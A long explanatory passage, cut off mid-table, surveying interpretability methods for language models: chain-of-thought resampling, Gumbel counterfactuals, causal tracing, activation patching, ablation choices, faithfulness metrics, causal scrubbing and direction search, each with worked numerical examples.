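### Longer passages

Off-policy text can have a large effect if there is enough of it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured answer B. They chose 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied each into a prompt with no hint, starting with only the first sentence and adding one sentence at a time. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

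*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a partial replication that omits the blackmail comparison, copied the same kind of text into two smaller models. With the whole chain of thought inserted, the share of hinted answers rose from 29% to 93% in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 31% to 77% in Qwen3-1.7B. These increases are weak evidence of persuasion, since a complete chain of thought usually states its conclusion, but they do show that models don't generally ignore text from another model.

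Qwen3 resisted text that contradicted the answer it tended to give without help. On seven questions where that answer was correct, it followed correct reasoning about 98% of the time and misleading reasoning about 15% of the time. On six others where that answer was wrong, it followed misleading reasoning about 97% of the time and correct reasoning only 23%, so the first result does not show an ability to spot bad arguments. The pattern across both groups agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that resistance depends more on the direction of the text than on its source.

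### Keeping the random draws fixed

Resampling can show how often a model blackmails with and without a sentence in its reasoning, but not what would have happened in one particular chain of thought, because a new continuation differs from the original in its random draws as well as in the edit. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to keep those draws fixed.

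A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the probability of a token is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens. One way to sample from these probabilities is to add to each score a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, and pick the token with the highest total. The added numbers are then the only source of randomness. The example below uses invented scores.

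| Next word | Score before the change | Noise | Total before | Score after the change | Total after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| threaten | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| warn | 1.5 | 0.9 | **2.4** | 1.2 | **2.1** |
| wait | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The model originally wrote "warn". After the change, "wait" is the most probable word in a fresh draw, at 45%, but with the original sampling noise the model would still have written "warn".

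The noise behind an existing text is unknown, but Ravfogel and colleagues can draw noise values that are consistent with it. For each position in the text:

1. Draw a total for the token that was actually chosen, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of Σ exp(score).
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own score, allowing only values below the winner's.
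3. Subtract the scores from the totals, which leaves the noise.

Running the changed model with this noise gives a counterfactual text, which might have appeared in place of the original. Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to look for side effects of edits to a network. One edit changed the weights of GPT-2 XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. On continuations of random Wikipedia sentences, which were unrelated to the Louvre, the original and counterfactual texts still differed by about 10 to 15%.

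For sentences about the Louvre, 54.6% of the counterfactual texts mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details often changed too. In one text, the museum's founding "in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre" became "in 1108 by Pope Hadrian". Ravfogel and colleagues count this as a failure to make a minimal change. But a museum in Rome might well have had a Roman founder, and someone studying the total effect of the move would want the founder to change.

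Ravfogel and colleagues openly discuss a deeper difficulty with the method, which is that different sampling procedures can produce the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened. Suppose the model instead picks a random point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into segments for "threaten", "warn" and "wait" in that order, with lengths equal to their probabilities. With the scores in the table, an original "warn" would become "wait" about 99% of the time. With Gumbel noise, it would stay "warn" about 73% of the time. No experiment on the model's outputs can show which is right. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise by its simplicity and its long use in theories of human choice. These reasons make it a reasonable convention, but they don't show that it describes the model correctly.

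Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, study changes to the meaning of a text, which they distinguish from such changes to a network. They keep the statements that the change can't affect and have the model generate the others again, much as in resampling. Ravfogel and colleagues' framework also lets a researcher set particular tokens, so in principle it could show whether a given chain of thought would still have ended in blackmail without its third sentence. But the framework ties the noise to numbered positions in the text. If the replacement sentence is one token longer than the original, the noise that helped select "Kyle" instead helps select a neighbouring word, and the two continuations are soon little more alike than two separate draws.

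## Noise or a swapped name in a factual prompt

Changing a prompt or a chain of thought shows which text an answer depends on, but not which part of the network uses that text. Activation patching can identify that part by copying activations from one run of the model into another. The two runs have to differ, so researchers must decide how to alter the prompt. For factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they have mainly either added random noise to the landmark's name or replaced that name with another landmark's. The two methods can lead researchers to different parts of the same network.

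### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used noise to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They called their method causal tracing. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method has three runs:

1. Clean run: give the model the prompt and save its activations at every token and layer.
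2. Corrupted run: add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the Space Needle, so that the model will probably give a wrong answer.
3. Restored run: keep the noise, but overwrite the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.

The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer. If P is the probability of "Seattle", then:

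- total effect of the noise = P(clean) − P(corrupted);
- indirect effect of an activation = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

On 1,000 facts that the model knew, noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where it raised the probability by up to 8.7 percentage points on average.

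Each layer has an attention step and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

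### An input that no text produces

Like any shifted embedding, a noised one belongs to no token, and it is also far from any real embedding. The noise had three times the standard deviation of real embeddings, so the noised embeddings had about √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times the normal spread. With noise of only one standard deviation, the total effect was too small for the method to work.

Meng and colleagues got similar results when they changed the shape of the noise or extended it to the token after the subject. But these checks all used noise, so they couldn't show whether real text would give the same result.

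Zhang and Nanda (2023) made that comparison in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", with the same number of tokens in both prompts of a pair. Each is a minimal pair, so the clean and corrupted runs both use real text. They also tested four other tasks, on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

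| Task | Model | Noise compared with a swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling a fact | GPT-2 XL | Noise gives a clear peak around layer 16, which is barely visible with a swap. |
| Adding or subtracting | GPT-J | A swap gives a sharper peak, by up to four times. |
| Choosing between two names | GPT-2 small | The two methods find somewhat different attention heads. |
| Continuing "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45 | GPT-2 small | Noise finds extra heads. |
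| Completing the description of a Python function | A four-layer model | Noise usually finds extra heads. |

An attention head is one of several units in an attention step, each of which draws information from earlier tokens in its own way.

On one of Zhang and Nanda's measures in the year task, noise found three of the five helpful heads that the swap found, although they describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly disjoint. The larger problem was that noise also found heads that earlier research on the task had not identified.

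The peak in the factual task also depended on restoring several layers together. With noise, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one.

### Does noise disturb attention?

Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of disturbance in the model on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had identified "name mover" heads, which copy a name into the output, and "S-inhibition" heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John". The swap replaced it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

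On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name. The swap preserved this pattern with the names' roles reversed. With noise, they gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John".

This split is weak evidence of damage. If the model can't identify the second name, it can't determine which name was repeated, so dividing attention between the two is reasonable.

In a second, more convincing test, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activations of the S-inhibition heads and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts the scores into probabilities. They rescaled the difference so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run. The result was 1.04 after a name swap but only 0.49 after noise, so the noise had probably disturbed something else that the name movers depend on. Zhang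 and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

Probability can hide attention heads that work against the right answer, which is a reason to prefer the logit difference. After the name swap, the right answer, "Mary", had a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. Noise left it at 13%, which made these heads easier to detect.

For factual prompts, the two methods may also disagree because they measure different things. Noise removes everything the model could learn from the name, including that it refers to a landmark. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for Kinkakuji Temple leaves the model able to tell that the subject is a landmark. If the middle layers partly work out what kind of thing the subject is, restoring them would help more after noise than after a swap. The weak peak after a swap would then be correct, but it would reflect only how the model distinguishes one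 landmark from the other. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak found with noise is an illusion.

They still recommend swaps where possible, because natural prompts produce natural activations. This is true of the two original runs, but the patched run combines activations from both. Grant and colleagues proved that such combinations can be ones that no ordinary prompt produces.

Swaps have since become the usual choice. Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that researchers had rarely used noise in recent work. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, explains patching with an example that swaps the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum.

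### What a pair leaves out

A swap can reveal only the components that respond differently to the two prompts, as in the example of the Colosseum and the Louvre, so the result depends on which word changes. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John", they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, they found all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads.

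*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) contains minimal pairs for 29 grammatical tasks. In one pair, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Templates keep the other words the same in both sentences.

Because "senators" appears in both prompts, patching can show where the model represents the subject's number, but not how it avoids matching the verb to the nearer noun. Varying "senators" instead would change the relevant activations, but the correct verb would stay the same, so there would be little change in the output to measure.

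CausalGym scores a patch by how far it moves the model from one verb to the other:

log odds-ratio = log[P(is)/P(are) before the patch × P(are)/P(is) after it].

If "is" starts out six times as likely as "are", and the patch makes "are" four times as likely as "is", the score is log(24), or about 3.2.

Even with natural pairs, a high score can be misleading. Arora and colleagues changed activations along a single direction rather than replacing them entirely. In their largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, a method that searched for the most effective direction scored 9.95. A direction taken from a simple classifier, trained to read the grammatical feature from the activations, scored 3.42. But the search was powerful enough to also make the model give arbitrary answers. On a measure that adjusts for this, the classifier's direction scored higher, 3.79 to 2.48.

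The requirement for equal numbers of tokens also limits which examples researchers can use, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) leaves out any that don't meet it.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". The benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore pairs every prompt with a fixed altered version. This makes methods comparable, but none of them can find a component that responds identically to both prompts in every pair.

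### Gradient estimates of a swap

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, so researchers often use attribution patching, the fast gradient-based approximation mentioned earlier. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied how far this estimate is from the true effect. For a change δ in an activation:

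error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms.

H measures the curvature of the output, meaning how quickly its gradient changes. Suppose the output is x² and a swap moves x from 1 to 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the gradient estimate of the change is 2 × 2 = 4. The true change is 8, and the curvature term is the missing 4. If x moved only to 1.1, the estimate would be 0.20 and the true change 0.21. Swapping a name is usually closer to the large step.

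Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component, so looking at the component alone doesn't reveal it. In the name task on GPT-2, exact patching ranked one head 7th out of 144, while the gradient estimate put it 27th.

For the five most important components, the average error was 15 to 22% of the range of true effects in the name task and 42 to 69% in the factual task. These tests replaced one token in the factual task with a random one but used a swap in the name task, so the higher error doesn't necessarily mean the factual task is harder to approximate.

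Adding the curvature term in five small steps lowered the error from 18.1% to 3.0% on the name task with GPT-2, but only from 60.8% to 56.9% on factual prompts with Gemma-2-9B. In a separate test with landmark swaps, a one-step correction cut the average error by 54% on one small model and 59% on another.

A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), measures the errors exactly on a few factual prompts and corrects for them on others. This works because a component's error tends to be similar across prompts, and it cut the error in the components' average effects by 75 to 79%.

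### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Even with exact patching, the result depends on the direction of the patch. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run with corrupting it in a clean run. Restoring one name mover in GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 2.58, while corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.29. They call this gap an interaction, because it measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

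The interaction depends on the pair of prompts. For example, suppose the output is c × r, where c is the component's activation, r stands for the rest of the network, and both equal 1 in the corrupted run.

| c and r in the clean run | Effect of restoring c | Effect of corrupting c | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0.10 | 1.1 × 1.1 − 1 × 1.1 = 0.11 | 0.01 |

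When the runs are close, the two effects nearly agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove more generally that the interaction is at most the product of how far the component's output moves, how far the signals that bypass it move, and the greatest curvature of the later computation. If the later computation is linear, there is no interaction, however far apart the runs are.

They then ranked all the attention heads by each effect and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.996 for pairs that differ in whether one word is singular or plural, 0.919 when two names swap roles, and 0.509 when every name changes. For GPT-2 medium, the correlation when every name changes was only 0.15.

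The number of changed words predicts this distance poorly. The usual swap for the year task changes only the last two digits of a year to 01, yet the correlation for that task was 0.513.

Closely matched prompts give more consistent rankings, but they can hide part of the computation. Four heads in GPT-2 small help detect repeated names. When two names trade roles, both prompts still contain a repeated name, and all four heads drop out of the top 26. Replacing every name with a different one removes the repetition, and one of the four then ranks second. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what each component does, and a wide range of prompts for checking that a proposed explanation covers the whole task.

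## Removing attention heads from a circuit in GPT-2

The name movers and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small belong to one of the most studied circuits in language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain how the model finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. To check their explanation, Wang and colleagues removed every attention head that it left out and measured how well the remaining heads did the task. The later layers always receive some value from each head, so removing a head means choosing a value to replace its output.

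### The circuit and its backups

The sentences come from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of them, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple procedure gives the right answer:

1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues report that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out most of this procedure. The circuit includes the heads that detect the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. It also includes heads that lower the score of the right answer, perhaps because this limits the loss from confident mistakes.

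When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over copying the name. They called eight of these heads backup name movers. The backups seem to form a pathway that appears only after the removal, although some already behaved much like name movers before it. A head can therefore be important on ordinary text even if removing it has little effect.

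With every head outside the circuit removed, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer, came even closer to the full model, so a good score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. These were usually close, but a search for the worst case found a set of heads whose removal left them 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original logit difference.

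One test added a sentence to the text, such as "Mary had a good day", instead of removing heads, so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. This result from natural text is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but it can't show which heads detect the repetition.

### Four replacements for a head's output

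Let A(x) be a head's normal output on text x, and M(x, a) the model's output when a researcher sets the head's output to a. Then:

- zero ablation = M(x, 0);
- mean ablation = M(x, m), where m is the average of A over a dataset;
- resample ablation = M(x, A(x′)), where x′ is a random other text from the dataset;
- optimal ablation = M(x, a*), where a* is the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to its normal ones, averaged over the dataset.

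Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. No formula gives a*, the constant that makes the circuit best imitate the full model, so they start from the mean and improve it in small steps using gradients. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same but chooses the constant that makes the circuit best predict the text in the dataset, which may be a different constant.

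All four methods discard what the head computed about the current text, but they differ in what else they keep or add.

| Method | What remains | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Nothing from the head | The later layers also lose the head's average output. |
| Mean | Whatever is the same across the dataset | The head's output no longer varies. |
| Resample | The head's usual range of values | The head supplies information about another text. |
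| Optimal | Whatever constant output helps most | The head may output a value that no text produces. |

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. They used mean ablation instead, which required them to choose a dataset to average over. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, and an average over those sentences could still contain the information that a name repeats, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged separately for each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

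### A mean that no text produces

Suppose a head outputs a single number, h, which is 2 for half of all texts and 6 for the other half. A later layer computes (h − 4)², which is 4 in both cases.

| Method | Value of h | Output (normally 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 16 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 |
| Resample | 2 or 6 | 4 |
| Optimal | 2 or 6 | 4 |

Zero and mean ablation make the head look important, while resampling and optimal ablation make it look irrelevant. The first two correctly show that the later layer works only if h is 2 or 6, and the other two correctly show that it doesn't matter which.

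Some real activations have this shape. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers that make up an attention head's output. They show a neuron in RoBERTa whose values cluster around two points, neither of them zero. Most of the neurons they examined had a single cluster around zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same for them.

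They also removed a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% when they set each neuron to its most common value, 49.7% with mean ablation, 48.0% with zero ablation, and between 17.9% and 27.0% with resampling. This comparison is unfair to resampling as Wang and colleagues' successors use it, because the new values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text instead of similar prompts. But it shows that realistic-looking values from the wrong text can do more damage than a constant.

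### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model's predictions, and they want to measure only the first. The first, deletion, removes what the component computed about the text. The second, spoofing, adds false information, which can make the model treat the text as a different one or respond in a way it never did in training.

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm, never does more expected harm than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and mean ablation also use a constant. Resample ablation picks the replacement at random, independently of the current text, so its expected harm is an average of the harms from particular constants and can't be lower than the harm from the best one. Since all four methods remove everything the component computed about the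 current text, Li and Janson attribute any extra harm from the other three to spoofing.

The comparison covers every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from patching in activations from the same sentence with different names.

| Method | Harm from optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with patching |
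| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Compared with optimal ablation, zero ablation makes a typical component look about nine times as important by this measure, and mean ablation makes it look about three times as important.

The proof shows that optimal ablation does the least harm, but not that the least harm is the right measure of a component's role. If a head mainly signals that a name should come next, a constant can supply that signal on every sentence in the task. The head will then look unimportant, even though the model needs its output. The constant can also be a value the head never produces, chosen because later layers happen to handle it well.

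This matters more when researchers remove most of a network, because they then fit many constants together with the circuit. For circuits with 1,000 connections between components, the error relative to the full model's predictions was 62% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resampling. Li and Janson conclude that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than researchers had thought. But part of the improvement may come from constants that put the circuit into a state the full model never uses.

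They also point out that, under optimal ablation, the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand is close to the best circuit of its size, which had only 29% less error. Under the other ablation methods, a search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less error. This difference favours optimal ablation if the handmade circuit is nearly correct, but Wang and colleagues' own worst-case test suggests that it's incomplete.

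### Faithfulness scores above 100%

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% also depends on how they ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated it with small changes. The score is:

faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference).

Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Removing heads at every token position, instead of only at positions where the circuit didn't include them, also lowered the score. Removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised it. Across combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one, to above 100%.

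Miller and colleagues think the circuit is best represented by specific connections at specific positions. When the circuit was tested that way, its median score was well over 100%, which means its output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. A circuit can get such a score if the removal also disables heads that make the right answer less likely.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 3. Wang and colleagues average the logit differences first, which gives 3/3.5, or 86%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (50% + 300%)/2, or 175%. The second calculation also gave substantially higher scores on real sentences. Scores for individual sentences varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands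 of percent, so the average can look reasonable even if the circuit behaves unlike the model on many sentences.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, turns resampling into a general test of an explanation. The researcher first states what each important part of the network computes and which parts don't matter. The test then makes the swaps that the explanation implies are harmless:

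1. If a part doesn't matter, replace its activation with one from a random text.
2. If a part represents some feature, replace its activation with one from a random text that has the same value of that feature.
3. Apply the same rules to the inputs of each important part, working backwards to the original text.

If the explanation is that a head signals only the position where the repeated name first appeared, the head's output should be interchangeable between any two sentences that share that position, whatever the names are. A more precise explanation allows more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass.

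When people say that a head doesn't matter, they usually mean that its information about the current text is irrelevant to the task, rather than that the network would work without the head. Resampling tests this claim directly, because it keeps the head's usual range of outputs and breaks only their connection to the current text. Zero and mean ablation break that connection too, but they also hold the output constant, possibly at a value that never occurs when the network runs normally.

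Redwood Research tried the method on a small model that checks whether brackets balance. Two versions of their explanation, each covering part of the mechanism in detail, preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and a version that combined them preserved 72%. They also tested a common account of how a two-layer model copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This account preserved only 35%, but allowing information to flow through more pathways raised that to 86%.

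### Mixing activations from different texts

Like patches, resampled activations can each be natural on their own but not in combination. If the earlier example has a second head whose output k always equals h, and the later layer computes (h − 4)(k − 4), the normal output is again 4. Resampling both values from the same other text leaves it at 4. But if the values come from separate texts, half the time one is 2 and the other is 6, a pair that no text produces, and the output is −4.

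Defenders of the test can fairly reply that the agreement between the heads is part of the mechanism, so an explanation that allows their activations to be swapped separately is incomplete. But the drop in performance still doesn't show whether a head carries information that the task needs or only has to agree with another head. Redwood Research reduces such conflicts by taking all the unimportant inputs to any one component from the same text. Even with this restriction, a single run of the bracket test combined activations from up to 51 texts.

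Separate sampling can also make a bad explanation look good. Suppose two heads each add the same unwanted noise, either +1 or −1, to a sum. The total noise is then +2 or −2, and its average square is 4. If the two values come from separate texts, they cancel half the time and the average square falls to 2. The altered network may perform better because the test has removed a correlation that the explanation ignored. Redwood Research lists this among the method's limitations.

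One author later said of scores such as 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." According to another retrospective comment, the negative results led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later.

### Whether the removal defines the task

Miller and colleagues argue that the right way to remove a head depends on the research question, because the choice partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. A researcher who wants to know how the model produces the whole answer, including why it outputs a name at all, should use zero ablation. A researcher who wants to know how the model picks the right name once the context calls for one should replace the head's output with its mean over similar sentences, which preserves that context.

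Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network whose weights come directly from a known program. For each position in a text, the network calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries the position numbers, which the calculation needs but which are the same for every text. Resampling replaces these numbers with identical ones, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation erases them. An earlier study counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and faulted three search methods for missing it, although all three used resampling. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

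*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, expresses the difference by splitting a head's output into two parts:

A(x) = μ + δ(x).

μ is the head's average output, and δ(x) is the difference between its output on text x and that average. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), while zero ablation removes both. The paper uses zero ablation and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model's performance depends on the head when nothing replaces it. The paper also reports that mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. This is a weaker reason to use zero ablation, because variation in those groups' outputs may have mattered about equally.

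A 2026 forum report describes a case in which the choice between zero ablation and mean ablation reversed the conclusion. The experiment used Google's Gemma 2 2B and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations into many features. One feature activated when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. Zeroing one attention head cut this feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that the head was activating it, but mean ablation of the same head raised the activation by 7%.

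The equation suggests that the feature may depend on μ, the head's constant output, and hardly at all on what the head detects in a particular text. But the average came from the same test sequences, which all contained a repeated token, so it may have preserved part of the signal that something repeats. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences with three different names. Averages from sequences without repetition would help settle the question. In the same experiment, removing another head cut a different feature by about 30% with both methods, which is more convincing evidence of a connection.

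Miller and colleagues' view explains the gap between zero and mean ablation well, but it is less able to explain the threefold gap between mean and optimal ablation. Mean and optimal ablation both replace the head's output with a constant, and both can preserve the context that the task's sentences share, so some of the gap must come from how the particular constant affects later layers. Zeroing a head in GPT-2 can also cause backup heads to take over and may give later layers values outside their usual range, so it doesn't simply show how the model builds an answer from nothing.

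### Larger models

Zero and mean ablation often agree better in newer models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B as important for mathematics and removed them. Performance on school maths problems dropped by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads. Performance on general tasks dropped by 1.0% with either method, so broad damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop in maths performance.

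In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero and mean ablation to remove whole circuits of attention heads and MLPs. They tested six tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the drops in accuracy from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97.

Much of this agreement may reflect general damage to the model. With one of the two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit under zero ablation, and 1.6 points more under mean ablation. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, and their correlation was lower, at 0.80 to 0.86. Methods that agree about whole circuits can also disagree sharply about one head, as in Gemma 2.

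Keeping a few heads and removing all the others is a less stable test. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used this test on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the scores varied more with zero ablation than with mean ablation. In the larger model, one comparison group of heads preserved much of the accuracy when the researchers zeroed all the other heads, but removing that group did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The researchers suggest that such scores can reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that were interfering with the task.

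The same kind of removal can also produce different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search based on activation patching to extract 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Every prompt required the model to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, but some prompts used common tokens and others used rare ones. The circuits contained different connections, even when the search was repeated with tokens of similar frequency. Yet connections found with one group of tokens also helped on prompts from the other groups. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

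They found these similarities by testing only the connections the search had selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. Doing so here raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid how much the circuits depended on connections the search had left out.

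## Activation patches that work through unnatural pathways

Removing an attention head replaces its entire output, but the information researchers are looking for may take up only a small part of that output. In the name task, for example, GPT-2 small has to track whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, which is one yes-or-no fact in a residual stream of 768 numbers. To change only this fact, researchers replace part of an activation with values from another prompt. Even when both prompts are ordinary English, the patched activation mixes two internal states, and the network may respond to the mixture in a way it never responds to text.

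### Searching for a direction

A feature rarely has one number to itself. As Geiger and colleagues point out, replacing whole variables can't isolate a quantity that is spread across overlapping sets of them. Researchers therefore often treat a feature as a direction v, a list of weights whose squares add up to 1. The feature's value in an activation h is p = v · h, the sum of each number in h times its weight. To copy the feature from a source run into a target run, they compute:

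patched h = h(target) + [p(source) − p(target)] × v.

This changes the activation along v and nothing at right angles to it.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding the direction v to patch. The researcher starts with a hypothesis, such as "the model computes whether the repeated name came first, then uses this to pick the other name". The hypothesis predicts what the model should output if that intermediate fact changed. The search patches a direction between many pairs of prompts and uses gradients to adjust it, with the model's weights fixed, until the outputs match the predictions as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the output matches the prediction.

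The paper reports perfect alignments for two simple relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's). But the entailment variable broke down into information about which words were present, so a perfect score is not enough to establish what a direction represents.

The score also depends on how freely the search can translate activations into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a search that can use any translation, not only linear ones, can match any network to any algorithm. We would then learn nothing about the network from a perfect match. Such scores are informative only when combined with an assumption about how models encode information.

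### A direction made of two useless ones

Straight directions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a tiny network that takes a number x, computes three internal numbers and outputs y:

- h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x;
- y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, so Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected. They call h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

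| Direction patched | Internal state after the patch | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The feature's value is 5/√2 in the source and 1/√2 in the target, so the patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃. The feature's value differs between the runs only because h₁ differs, and h₁ has no effect on the output. The patch changes the output only through h₂, which is otherwise the same in every run. A search that checks only the output can't distinguish this direction from the right one.

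Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that represents the order of the names, once in the residual stream and once inside an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

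| What they patched | Residual stream | MLP |
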